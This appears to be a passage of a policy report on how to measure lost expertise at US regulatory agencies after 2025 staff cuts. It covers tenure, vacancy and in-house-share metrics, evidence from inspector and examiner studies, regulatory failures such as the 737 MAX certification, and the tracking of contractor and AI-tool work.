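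GAO interviewed 61 SEC employees in May and June 2025, and 33 of them said that departing colleagues had unique knowledge or specific subject-matter expertise. The sample was not representative, and people tend to speak well of colleagues who have just left, but the interviews are one of the few 2025 sources on what departing staff knew. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Staff Cuts Threaten Company Filing Reviews, Watchdog Says* (2025) reports that between February and August, the SEC lost 27 of the 299 people who review company disclosures, or 9 percent.

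American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation lost 20 percent of its staff in 2025, by its inspector general's count, and that its office supervising complex banks lost about the same share.

### Newcomers and senior staff

Federal employees serve a probationary period, usually one or two years, after joining or being promoted to supervisor. Agencies can dismiss employees more easily during this period, and in early 2025 many did. GAO found that 19 percent of probationary employees left during the year, compared with about 15 percent of all staff, according to Federal News Network. At the Energy Department, the figures were 34 and 19 percent.

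The NRC, by contrast, lost a smaller share of its probationary staff (about 11 percent) than of its staff as a whole (about 17 percent, slightly lower in this analysis than in GAO's June report). Mean tenure rises when an agency loses mostly junior staff, as in the hypothetical unit, and falls when it loses mostly senior staff. The NRC's kind of loss is more urgent for a regulator with reviews to finish this year, while losing junior staff does more harm a decade later.

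DeSilver found that the share of federal workers with less than two years' service fell from 16.2 percent to 10.3 percent in 2025. Their number fell by roughly 160,000, whereas GAO counted about 53,000 probationary departures at the agencies it studied. Much of the drop therefore probably came from people reaching two years of service without new hires taking their place in the under-two-years group. Separation rates don't measure this lack of hiring, which is a good reason to report the replacement ratio beside them.

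*Expertise replaced*, from the Partnership for Public Service, reports that the Senior Executive Service, the government's highest career managers, shrank by nearly 30 percent after December 2024. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lost 42.9 percent of its career executives, and the Geological Survey lost 70.6 percent. These losses are alarming for how an agency is run, but they are a weaker measure of lost technical judgment, which depends more on the staff who review the files.

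### The case for the cuts, and plans to hire

E&E News' *Trump slashed 95,000 jobs across science agencies* reports that the administration and its supporters say the cuts were needed to reduce wasteful spending. If an agency had more people than its work required, a successful reduction would produce a low replacement ratio. Staffing indicators cannot show whether an agency was overstaffed, because they do not distinguish surplus reviewers from indispensable ones.

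The administration also expects some regulators to grow again. The Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says* quotes an official who expected the NRC to be "almost certainly going to be growing in the coming years" as companies applied to build reactors. The NRC's budget request for fiscal year 2027 is nevertheless about 8 percent below the previous year's budget, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026).

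In March 2026 OPM launched an initiative to connect people at the start of their careers with federal jobs. The SEC plans to revise its own early-career hiring by October 2026 to focus on merit and practical skills. Dawn Locke, GAO's director of strategic issues, told Federal News Network that it was "a bit difficult to understand the reasoning" of recruiting young staff so soon after more than 50,000 early-career employees had left. The recruits will raise headcount and lower the vacancy rate as soon as they arrive, but they will not add to the count of staff with more than ten years' service until the late 2030s. Agencies could raise that count sooner by hiring or bringing back people with long service.

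### The Energy Department's cleanup office

The Office of Environmental Management runs the nuclear cleanup at Hanford and other sites, and its federal staff oversee the work. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the number of federal staff fell from 1,272 in fiscal year 2023 to 856 at the end of fiscal year 2025. In 2023 the office said it needed 1,515. GAO puts the resulting vacancy rate at 45 percent, although 856 staff out of 1,515 would make it 43.5 percent.

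The office's overall vacancy rate was 45 percent, but the shortage varied by occupation. Fourteen nuclear engineers left in fiscal year 2025, and the office had 19 remaining, fewer than half of the 42 it needed. Eight of the 19 will be eligible to retire by 2030. The office had 174 general engineers, about half of what it needed, and a 30 percent vacancy rate among physical scientists.

Officials told GAO in December 2025 that 59 posts considered especially important to safety were vacant (Nuclear News, *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM*, 2026). Several sites are short of facility representatives and project directors, who need at least a year of training to qualify fully.

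The office has since proposed a staffing level of 950. With the same 856 people at work, that lowers the vacancy rate from 45 percent to about 10. The office also has approval to hire 174 people, some from elsewhere in the department, which would take it past 950 if nobody else left. The lower staffing level may be justified if the office has less to oversee, but officials said in March 2026 that they did not plan to change the scope of the work to match any change in staff numbers. An agency that revises its estimate of the staff it needs should publish the vacancy rate under both the old and new estimates.

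### Credentials as a count

Counting degrees and licences seems to make staffing figures a closer measure of expertise, since a doctorate in metallurgy is more relevant to cracked steel than length of service is. But the share of staff with such qualifications can mislead in the same way as mean tenure. If 20 members of a 100-person unit have relevant doctorates, and the unit loses 4 of them and 26 other people, the share rises from 20 to 23 percent. The number of doctorates is the safer figure to watch because it shows the loss, falling from 20 to 16.

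It is hard to tell from public data whether an employee's expertise is relevant. The records give education level and occupation, but a doctorate in steam flow counts the same as one in medieval history. Analysts often use occupation instead. Zhang, for example, found that the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12 percent in 2025, after falling by 8 percent over the previous 26 years. That total includes both scientists who do research and those who evaluate other people's research.

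Agencies can measure expertise better using their internal records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks its staff's qualifications, expertise and experience in employee profiles, which managers use to find specialists. A qualification earned for a specific job is better evidence of expertise than a degree, particularly if the holder has to renew it. But a profile can list a qualification long after its holder last used it.

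### The nuclear industry's knowledge-loss score

Nuclear plants faced a wave of retirements long before 2025 and developed a way to decide whose departure to prepare for. IAEA's *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006) set out the method and named regulatory bodies among those at risk. Training slides from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, give the formula:

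Total attrition factor = retirement factor × position risk factor

The retirement factor rises as a person's expected retirement approaches. Managers set the position risk factor by how critical the post is and how hard its knowledge would be to replace. The organisation then makes a plan to retain the knowledge of the people with the highest scores, and reviews the plan as people join and leave.

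Suppose the ten-person reactor unit scores both factors from 1 to 5:

- A retires next year and shares most skills with colleagues: 5 × 3 = 15.
- B has several years to go and is the only judge of test rigs: 2 × 5 = 10.
- E retires next year and is easy to replace: 5 × 1 = 5.
- J is far from retirement and is the only person who can judge emergency instructions: 1 × 5 = 5.

The ranking sensibly puts A and B ahead of E, but it gives E and J the same score. Losing J would leave nobody able to catch one kind of error, while the remaining staff could still catch every kind without E. Because the score is a product, a low chance of retirement can offset an irreplaceable skill, so a unit should review everyone with a position factor of 5, whatever their score.

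Forecasts of retirement dates also miss people who leave for other reasons. In 2025, 312 of the 409 people who left the cleanup office took deferred resignation, an offer that no such forecast would have included. The IAEA's 2017 update recognises that plants also lose knowledge through resignations, transfers and promotions, and the *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, the South African power utility, pairs its position factor with an "attrition factor" instead of a retirement factor. An attrition factor is clearly better for a regulator, because the firms it regulates may want to hire its best reviewers at any age.

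The evidence for the score is mostly testimony. The IAEA says the method has proved useful at a number of power plants, and presents its guidance as expert opinion rather than a consensus of its member states. The position factor also depends on the judgment of managers, who can overlook the same skills here as in the IAEA's competence ratings. An agency with a map of errors can use the map to set the factor instead, giving a 5 to anyone who is the only person able to catch a particular error and a 4 to each person when only two can catch it.

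## Whether staffing figures track the ability to catch errors

A fall in an agency's experience stock or its number of staff with doctorates matters to the public only if the staff then catch fewer errors. Testing this requires records of both staffing and the errors that staff caught or missed. Agencies keep staffing records but rarely keep error records, because a missed error usually stays unknown until it does harm. Researchers have used substitutes for error records, such as how fast an agency finishes its rules, how officials elsewhere rate its staff, or how many products a firm recalls after an inspection. Some of these measure missed errors much more directly than others.

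### Bednar's index of policymaking capacity

Bednar's index is the broadest attempt to turn US personnel records into a single score. It uses five indicators and more than 190 million records, one per employee per year. Except for the share of jobs, each indicator describes only the staff whose official job descriptions mention policymaking.

| Indicator | What it stands for | Average |
|---|---|---|
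| Share with a college education | Scientific and technical knowledge | 74% |
| Mean length of service | Practical knowledge of government | 15.6 years |
| Mean salary | Ability to recruit and keep skilled people | $115,850 (2020 dollars) |
| Share of the agency's jobs that involve policymaking | How far the agency is organised around policymaking | 50% |
| Number of policymaking staff, as a logarithm | How many policies it can pursue at once | 6.28, or about 530 people |

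Capacity can't be observed directly, so a Bayesian statistical model estimates it from the five indicators, which should rise and fall with it. The model produces 5,590 yearly scores for 261 agencies from 1998 to 2021, with an average of zero and a range from −2.38 to 3.59. The NRC, the Environmental Protection Agency and the SEC are among the ten major agencies with the highest average scores. The Department of Homeland Security has the lowest.

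Bednar first checked whether the ranking was plausible. As expected, agencies that mainly regulate or that work in highly technical fields scored well, and agencies with a history of mismanagement scored badly. A plain count of policymaking staff put them in almost the opposite order. The check is fairly weak, because one of the five indicators is the share of jobs that involve policymaking, which would push regulators above law enforcement agencies even if the regulators' staff were no better.

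For the second check, Bednar used an outcome from outside the index, the number of days agencies took to move a significant rule from published proposal to final submission for White House review. Rules begun in the first terms of Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump took an average of 488 days. After adjustment for workload and politics, an agency one standard deviation above the mean in capacity was 12 percent more likely to finish a pending rule at any given time, and an agency one standard deviation below was 10 percent less likely.

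The score therefore predicts something about how agencies finish rules, which is a different task from catching errors. An agency might finish a rule early because able staff foresaw the objections to it, or because careless staff never looked for any. Bednar warns that the scores do not measure capacity for law enforcement, and suggests building similar indexes for other tasks. An oversight agency could build one from data on its inspectors and technical reviewers, but would still need a record of missed errors to check it against.

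The index would also be a poor way to detect a loss of expertise at any one agency. When Bednar replaced mean length of service with total years of service, the new scores correlated with the old ones at above 0.99. But a correlation across 261 agencies mostly reflects lasting differences between them. The two measures can rank agencies almost identically and still move in opposite directions at a single agency, as in the hypothetical unit whose mean tenure rose by 18 percent while its experience stock fell by 17 percent.

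### What officials elsewhere think

Another way to measure expertise is to ask people who deal with an agency. In *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill*, Richardson, Clinton and Lewis used a 2014 survey to which 3,551 of 14,698 senior federal officials replied (24 percent). A random group of respondents answered the question "How skilled are the workforces of the following agencies?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers preferred outside opinion because employees may be unwilling to call their own workplace unskilled. Their model corrects for harsh and generous raters and gives more weight to officials who have worked with the agency. Of the 159 agencies it covers, the Federal Reserve and the National Institutes of Health were rated among the most skilled and the Transportation Security Administration among the least.

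The survey and the index give different results for independent commissions such as the SEC, which Congress designed to be insulated from the president. According to Bednar, Neal Devins and David Lewis used the survey to compare these commissions with other agencies and found no detectable difference in skill. In the index, an agency one standard deviation higher in structural independence scores more than a quarter of a standard deviation higher in capacity.

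Part of the gap may come from what the index counts. The SEC can pay more than the standard federal scale, and a rule-writing body will have many policymaking jobs. Both raise a commission's score without making its reviewers better at finding flaws. The survey has limits too, since it asks about skill in general and many raters know a small commission only by reputation. Bednar gives two examples of commissions with moderate survey ratings and high index scores, the SEC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Richardson and colleagues left the energy commission off their chart of skill ratings because the estimate was too imprecise, so at least some of the disagreement could be noise.

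The survey may capture teamwork and good management, which personnel records hardly show, but it may also reflect politics, disputes over authority and recent news coverage. No test has shown that either measure tracks missed errors.

### Plant inspectors who return to the same plant

Studies of individual reviewers measure the ability to catch errors more directly, because they can compare a reviewer's conclusions with later outcomes. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) makes this comparison for FDA investigators who inspect medical device plants. An inspection ends with no action, a request for voluntary action, or official action. If investigators judge plants accurately, plants with worse inspection results should have more recalls later.

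INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) covers 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years. Inspection results predicted recalls but became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning to the same plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the recall hazard (the chance of a recall at any given moment) was 21 percent higher after the second visit and 57 percent higher after the third, whatever the inspection result.

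Earlier research had counted violations, but the team used recalls. Ball told Today's Medical Developments that a drop in violations could mean that the investigator had grown complacent or that the plant had improved, whereas recalls are "hard to manipulate". Recalls are still an imperfect record of missed problems, since the firm usually decides whether to recall a product.

The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* gives reason to worry about relying on length of service. Experience at other plants, even dozens of inspections, had almost no effect on how many recalls followed an investigator's inspection or how well its results predicted future recalls. Returning investigators also recorded official action about as often as newcomers did, so a manager who counted serious findings per inspector would not have noticed a problem.

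The appendix also separates two kinds of repeat visit. In 1,147 of 1,570 cases, the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection, and the coefficients imply a recall hazard about 22 percent higher for each such visit. In the other 423 cases, a colleague had inspected the plant in between, and the hazard was about 40 percent lower. The second figure rests on few visits, but it is evidence against the idea that knowing a plant well is harmful in itself, because investigators who return after a colleague still know the plant. They also have the colleague's findings to compare with their own.

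The FDA did not assign investigators at random, so troubled plants might have had both more repeat visits and more recalls. The models adjust for past recalls, the type and number of products, and lasting differences between firms, and the result held when the researchers also adjusted for lasting differences between investigators. Siemsen's explanation is that familiarity lets plant managers relax their standards. If so, the plant's behavior changes, and the investigator may be as skilled as ever. INFORMS reports an estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel.

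### Patent examiners and the time they get

The US Patent and Trademark Office offers a cleaner comparison, because most of its supervisors assign applications by the last digit of the serial number. Senior and junior examiners in the same technical field therefore get a similar mix of good and bad applications. In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) followed 9,846 applications filed in January 2001 to a final result. Examiners have to find earlier inventions, known as prior art, that would make an application unpatentable, so their citations of prior art are a rough measure of how hard they searched.

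| | Under 2 years' experience | 8 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 66% | 78% |
| Patents granted without a single rejection on the way | 11% | 24% |
| Earlier patents the examiner cited, per patent granted | 6.6 | 4.8 |

Longer service went with less scrutiny on all three measures. The most experienced examiners searched less, approved more applications, and approved more at the first attempt, without negotiation. They might have been quicker to see what was patentable and to negotiate an application into shape, but that would not explain the higher number of first-attempt approvals.

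To find out who was right, Lemley and Sampat looked at 2,761 applications that inventors had also filed with the European Patent Office. Among those the European office granted, senior US examiners granted slightly more than junior ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the 869 it rejected, the newest US examiners granted about 54 percent and the most experienced about 65 percent. Lemley and Sampat don't treat European decisions as a gold standard, because critics say that office is too lax as well. Still, this comparison is closer to a count of missed errors than citations or overall grant rates are. Because senior examiners granted more applications in both groups, they may have been more lenient in general and no worse at telling good applications from bad.

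Senior examiners differ from junior ones in more than experience. Stricter examiners might have left, though those who left within five years had granted patents at the same rate as those who stayed. Senior examiners can sign off their own work without review, and their knowledge of the field may be out of date. They also have less time for each application, because the office expects more work per hour from higher grades.

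Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed the same examiners through their careers, across 1.4 million applications, to separate the effect of examination time from that of experience. Promotion reduces the hours allowed per application, from 45.1 at pay grade GS-7 to 23.4 at GS-14 for artificial intelligence patents. Because promotions come at different points in different careers, and some pay rises leave the hours unchanged, the researchers could distinguish the effect of a promotion from that of another year in the job. As examination time fell by about half, the grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time also searched less and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work. The additional patents appear to have been weaker, since owners renewed them less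 often and later patents cited them less.

The effect of experience looked quite different after accounting for the time examiners had. In one version of the analysis, grant rates rose with years of service and then fell. In another, they fell throughout with years of service but jumped at each promotion. The conclusion that these extra patents were mistakes rests on the assumption that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, which Frakes and Wasserman did not test.

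An agency that has just lost staff should therefore look at hours per file as well as tenure. If the hypothetical unit shrank from 100 people to 70 and received the same number of files, reviewers would have 30 percent less time for each one. Based on the patent evidence, the harm from that lost time could easily outweigh the benefit of higher average tenure.

### Social auditors

Longer service seems to help in social auditing, where private firms check factories against the labour codes of the brands they supply. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries by one large auditing company. They compared audits of the same factory by different teams. They counted only violations that auditors interpret the same way everywhere, such as blocked exits and child labour, and found an average of 6.5 per audit.

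Teams recorded more violations the longer their most senior member had worked for the company, but each additional year added less. The published coefficients, which are rounded, imply that a team records roughly 28 percent more violations when that member has been there five years than when they have just joined, and that the effect peaks at around nine years. Teams also found about one more violation per audit when their best-trained member had taken seven more of the company's courses. Graduate degrees made no significant difference, but 87 percent of teams had no member with one, so the study is a weak test of credentials.

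As at the FDA, familiarity with a site was associated with worse results. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4 percent fewer violations. The difference was larger, at 8 percent fewer, when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand. An auditor can notice a locked exit and leave it out of the report, so these figures reflect both the ability to see violations and the willingness to report them.

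| Reviewers | Outcome | Experience in general | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device investigators | Later recalls | No measurable effect | Hazard 57% higher after a third visit to the same plant |
| Patent examiners, one month's applications | Grants | 11 points more grants after eight years | Not separated from time or supervision |
| Patent examiners, followed over time | Grants | Mixed, possibly stricter | 9 to 19 points more grants when time halves |
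| Social auditors | Violations recorded | More, levelling off | 4% fewer when an auditor returns |

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because a year of service brings several changes at once. A reviewer gets more practice and becomes more familiar with particular firms, but often also has a heavier caseload and less supervision. Practice probably helps, at least for the first several years, and the other changes can cancel the benefit. Personnel records combine all of these changes into one number, years of service. Most agencies could separate the effects cheaply, because their inspection and timekeeping records already show who visited which firm and how long each review took.

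### Turnover depends on who wants to hire the leavers

Two agencies with the same separation rate may be losing very different people. Economists have long debated whether employers keep their best staff and let weaker ones go, or lose their best to competitors. Bertelli and Lewis tested this in *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, using a survey of US federal executives from 2007 and 2008. They looked at knowledge that is valuable inside the agency but worth little elsewhere, such as how its internal systems work.

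Executives with more of this knowledge were less likely to say they planned to leave. But where outside jobs were plentiful, the effect disappeared and seemed to reverse, which suggests that those planning to leave were among the more capable. The survey recorded executives' intentions, not actual departures, and did not cover inspectors. Still, most regulators oversee firms that can use their staff's skills, so the same separation rate is probably more damaging when the industry is hiring than when it is laying people off.

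Separation rates also have to be compared with a normal level. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, and NBER Digest's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections* (2017) summarises the results. After a new administration took office, the departure rate of career senior executives was 1.6 percentage points, or 20 percent, higher than in other years, which implies a usual rate of about 8 percent. Turnover stayed high for about three years and rose most in agencies whose outlook clashed with the new president's. A modest rise after an election is therefore routine, but the nearly 30 percent fall in the number of senior executives after December 2024 is well outside that pattern.

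### What the figures showed before three failures

Inquiries into regulatory failures often describe staffing in detail, and it is tempting to pick warning signs from them.

The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 on how the agency had missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's operation and carried out three examinations and two investigations of it. Its staff never checked his supposed trades with an independent third party, a step that would have exposed him. One examination team consisted entirely of lawyers, and a member said the team had little experience of equity and options trading. The staff attorney on the last investigation had joined the SEC soon after law school, 19 months before taking on the case, and had never led an investigation.

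Most staffing figures would have looked healthy. Headcount was up because the SEC had hired heavily after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, and every lawyer on the team had a degree that looked relevant. But nobody assigned to the case knew options trading well, which a list matching each kind of error to the named people who could catch it would have shown. A count of newcomers might also have helped, although the agency's fast growth would have explained a high number.

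Staffing data gave a clearer signal at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people. The national commission on the spill reported in 2011 that the agency's budget had reached its lowest point in 1996, just as drilling moved into deep water. Pay was too low to attract people who understood the new technology. Almost half of the inspectors surveyed said they had not had enough training, and some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. Pay, budget and training records were available years before the explosion.

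Even a well-staffed inspectorate might not have prevented the blowout. The crew had misread a negative pressure test, which checks whether a well is sealed, and the agency's rules did not require such a test. Experts might well have written a better rule, but the lack of a requirement is a different failure from an inspector overlooking a violation.

In a third kind of case, an agency finds problems but is slow to get them fixed. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, describes one. From 2016 to 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent while the banking sector's assets grew by 37 percent, so assets per supervisor rose by about 41 percent. That ratio would have given an analyst years of warning, but supervisors had still found many of the bank's problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three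 times as many as its peers. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how serious the weaknesses were and had been too slow to force the bank to fix them. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Supervisors might have scored respectably on a test that measured only whether they could spot a problem.

### Agencies with the same readings that did not fail

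All three inquiries began after something had gone wrong, and investigators who know the outcome can nearly always find a staffing problem that seems to explain it. Such findings are weak evidence. The staff cuts and asset growth behind the Federal Reserve's ratio, for example, applied to the whole supervisory system, and most of the banks in that system did not fail.

Vacancy rates have the same problem. Bertelli and Lewis note that 15 to 20 percent of jobs at the Federal Emergency Management Agency were vacant as Hurricane Katrina approached in 2005, and they link the loss of experienced executives to the agency's poor response. The Energy Department's nuclear cleanup office recently had a vacancy rate of about 45 percent by GAO's count, without a comparable disaster. The two agencies do different work and may count vacancies differently, but the comparison suggests that a 20 percent vacancy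 rate is not a reliable danger threshold across agencies.

Suppose 5 of 50 agencies fail badly in a decade, and inquiries find high turnover beforehand at 4 of the 5. High turnover is a useful warning only if it was less common at the 45 agencies that nobody investigated.

| | If 36 of the other 45 had high turnover | If 9 of the other 45 had high turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies with high turnover | 40 | 13 |
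| Share of those that failed | 4 of 40 (10%) | 4 of 13 (31%) |
| Agencies without high turnover | 10 | 37 |
| Share of those that failed | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 37 (3%) |

The five inquiry reports would read the same in both cases, even though turnover is useless as a warning in the first and multiplies the risk by about eleven in the second.

Past failures can help identify indicators worth testing, but a proper test must also include agencies that had the same readings and did not fail. Researchers should also choose the indicator and its danger level before looking at the outcomes, because with enough staffing figures to choose from, one will fit any set of disasters. Large failures are too rare for such a test to produce results quickly, even with a perfect indicator. Recalls and wrongly granted patents are far more common, so the studies of individual reviewers could reach firmer conclusions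 than any inquiry. Seeded-error tests would provide outcomes even faster.

In 1983, the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and neighbouring states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. In a 2021 paper, the economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche compared institutions in that district with similar ones elsewhere. Examinations became much less frequent after the move, and the institutions grew faster and took more risks than those in other districts. The region's oil and property boom is an obvious alternative explanation, and this kind of comparison makes it less likely but can't rule it out. The move is still some of the best evidence that suddenly losing bank examiners leads to harm. It can't show how much of the harm came from losing the examiners' judgment rather than their working hours, because the district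 lost both at once.

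## Measuring how much analysis staff do themselves

An agency can keep all its reviewers and still give them less analysis to do. Contractors may run the calculations, a regulated firm may check its own design on the agency's behalf, or an AI tool may write the first draft of a review. The in-house share is the part of an agency's analysis that its own staff do. Personnel records don't contain it, so an agency has to calculate it from records of the work. The result depends heavily on what the agency counts.

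### Four counts of the same year

Suppose the ten-person reactor unit completes 200 reviews in a year, and each depends on one key calculation. Staff sign every review but independently redo the calculation in only 30. They spend 16,000 hours on the reviews, and contractors spend 4,000. Staff write the first draft of 50 reports, and contractors or an AI tool draft the other 150.

| Unit counted | Done by staff | Total | In-house share | Main weakness |
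|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions signed | 200 | 200 | 100% | Signing requires no analysis |
| Hours worked | 16,000 | 20,000 | 80% | An AI tool works no hours |
| Reports first drafted | 50 | 200 | 25% | Easy and hard reports count the same |
| Key calculations redone | 30 | 200 | 15% | Someone must know which steps are key |

The share of decisions signed by staff is nearly useless for measuring how much analysis they do. The law usually requires an official to sign, so the share stays at 100 percent regardless of who did the analysis. The staff share of hours worked is easy to calculate from timesheets and works reasonably well when contractors do the rest. But if staff worked 80 percent of the hours and an AI tool replaced the contractors, the staff share would rise to 100 percent without staff doing any more analysis.

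Counting drafts captures use of the AI tool, but it credits a reviewer who paraphrases the applicant's summary and not one who finds a serious mistake in an AI draft. The share of key calculations that staff do themselves is closest to what an oversight agency needs, and the agency's map of errors can serve as the list of steps. This measure takes the most work to collect, and it misses any step that nobody thought to list.

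Whichever unit an agency chooses, it should publish the number as well as the percentage. Suppose staff redid 30 calculations for 200 applications, a share of 15 percent. If applications doubled to 400 and staff still redid 30, the share would fall to 7.5 percent even though staff had as much practice as before. If applications fell to 100 and staff redid 20, the share would rise to 20 percent even though staff had a third less practice.

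### Contractors

US agencies already publish some information on contracted work. In 2009 Congress told civilian agencies to compile a yearly inventory of their service contracts, a requirement the Defense Department already had. Entries list the service, the contractor, the money spent and the contractor's labour, converted from hours into full-time workers. Agencies then review some contracts to check that contractors are not doing work that only officials may do.

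"Inherently governmental" functions are so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. Deciding whether to license a reactor is inherently governmental, but running a calculation for the official who decides usually isn't. A 2011 policy letter from the White House budget office added a second category, critical functions, which contractors may perform as long as the agency keeps enough capable employees to stay in control of its mission. The letter also warned against letting a contractor's product come so close to the final decision that the official has little left to decide.

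The rule on critical functions matters more for expertise, because an agency can contract out nearly all the analysis behind a decision while still making the decision itself. The inventories are a weak check on this. The reactor unit's 4,000 contractor hours would appear as about two full-time workers, under a heading such as engineering services. A reader could not tell whether those hours went to formatting reports or to the hardest calculations, or whether any employee could check the work. An agency could add this information by noting, for each contract, which errors on its map the contractor is supposed to catch and which employee could also catch them.

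### Regulated firms and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers do much of the work of certifying their own designs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises company employees to make findings on its behalf, and supervises them, under its Organization Designation Authorization programme. American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s* reports that the FAA's predecessor first delegated certification authority to Boeing's manufacturing teams in 1956, partly because the agency was short of resources.

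There is a reasonable case for delegation. Engineers in industry work with new technology every day, while those at the regulator can lose touch with it, and the FAA could not examine every part of every aircraft itself. Canadian and European regulators delegate too. The FAA does not let company delegates approve unproven technologies or exemptions from the rules, which it treats as inherently governmental decisions.

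Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an older aircraft. The design included new flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It did so repeatedly on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, told a Senate hearing after the second crash that the agency had at first retained oversight of MCAS because the system was new. Aviation Week's *FAA Had 737 MCAS Oversight; Delegated It To Boeing* reports that the FAA handed MCAS over once it was confident that Boeing had the expertise. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the aircraft's certification to Boeing, including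 the plans for the flight controls and stabilizer that covered MCAS. The FAA's in-house share was therefore 13 percent.

The Transportation Department's inspector general examined the certification twice. The first report (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) was a timeline without recommendations. The second, an audit published in February 2021, made 14 recommendations. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

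The misunderstanding began early, at a technical meeting in May 2012. Two lines of text in 482 slides mentioned MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2020). *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that MCAS did not get a detailed review because Boeing indicated it would not activate often. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify the significant changes from earlier models. Boeing listed 12 and included MCAS under one of them, "system revisions", instead of listing it separately.

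Boeing later expanded MCAS to also operate at lower speeds in normal flight. Courthouse News reports that FAA pilots testing the aircraft in the summer of 2016 knew about this, but the engineers responsible for certifying it had not been told. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that Boeing's briefings to other FAA staff mentioned the expansion but minimised its importance, and that the safety assessment it submitted left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. As a result, key FAA staff did not adequately understand when MCAS would activate, or the danger if it activated wrongly several times in one flight.

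FAA engineers began asking detailed questions in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the aircraft entered service. They drafted a report concluding that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from the safety assessment. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed. They never finalised it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

The 87 percent figure does not prove that delegation caused the failure. Boeing withheld information, and an FAA engineer who had kept the file might have received the same incomplete assessment. But an engineer who had to work out the effects of repeated activation independently would have needed to know when the system activated, and would probably have noticed that this was missing from the assessment. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegates was also small. Gates reports that it had 47 staff, including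 25 engineers and technical project managers, while Boeing's certification organisation had 1,500 people.

Moving the analysis of MCAS from the FAA to Boeing would have changed the overall percentage done by FAA staff very little. The FAA's share of the most dangerous steps would have changed more, but only if the FAA had known that MCAS was one of them, and it had left that judgment largely to Boeing. An agency that uses such a share should have its own staff list the most dangerous steps and review the list whenever a firm changes what a system does.

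The FAA has since taken back some of the work. When it recertified the 737 MAX in 2020, it kept the compliance findings for the design changes instead of delegating them, according to HSToday. It has also changed who certifies individual aircraft as they leave the factory, a later stage that does not reopen the design. It took that power from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, then partly returned it in September 2025. AVweb's *FAA Lets Boeing Certify 737 MAX, 787 Again* describes Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. A fixed rota guarantees inspectors some regular practice, whereas under case-by-case delegation their share can shrink without anyone deciding that it should.

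### AI tools

Work given to an AI tool is harder to trace than work given to a contractor or a delegate, because there may be no invoice for the hours and no agreement about who does what. FDA officials report that their AI tool, Elsa, saves time, but the time savings don't show how many reviews contain the tool's analysis or how often reviewers checked the original data behind a summary.

Federal agencies also publish inventories of their AI use cases, which an executive order first required in 2020. Each entry describes a purpose for which the agency uses AI, such as summarising reports of side effects, and the system's stage of development or deployment. A tool that one office opens twice a year and a tool that drafts every review can each count as one use case. To calculate an in-house share, an agency would also need to know how many files the tool was used on, which steps it performed,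 and what staff checked without it.

AI companies face a similar problem in measuring how much of their own research AI now does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47 percent of software developers use AI tools daily and that AI generates 50 percent of new code at Google. The unit matters, because the first figure is a share of people and the second a share of output. Neither measures how carefully anyone checks the code.

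Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which an agency could adapt. These include how often high-stakes decisions involve AI, how researchers divide their time, and how well past oversight caught errors. The last takes the most effort, because someone has to recheck finished work. They recommend reading the metrics together. Greater use of AI in important decisions might be harmless, but it would be much more worrying if defects in the AI's work were rising too.

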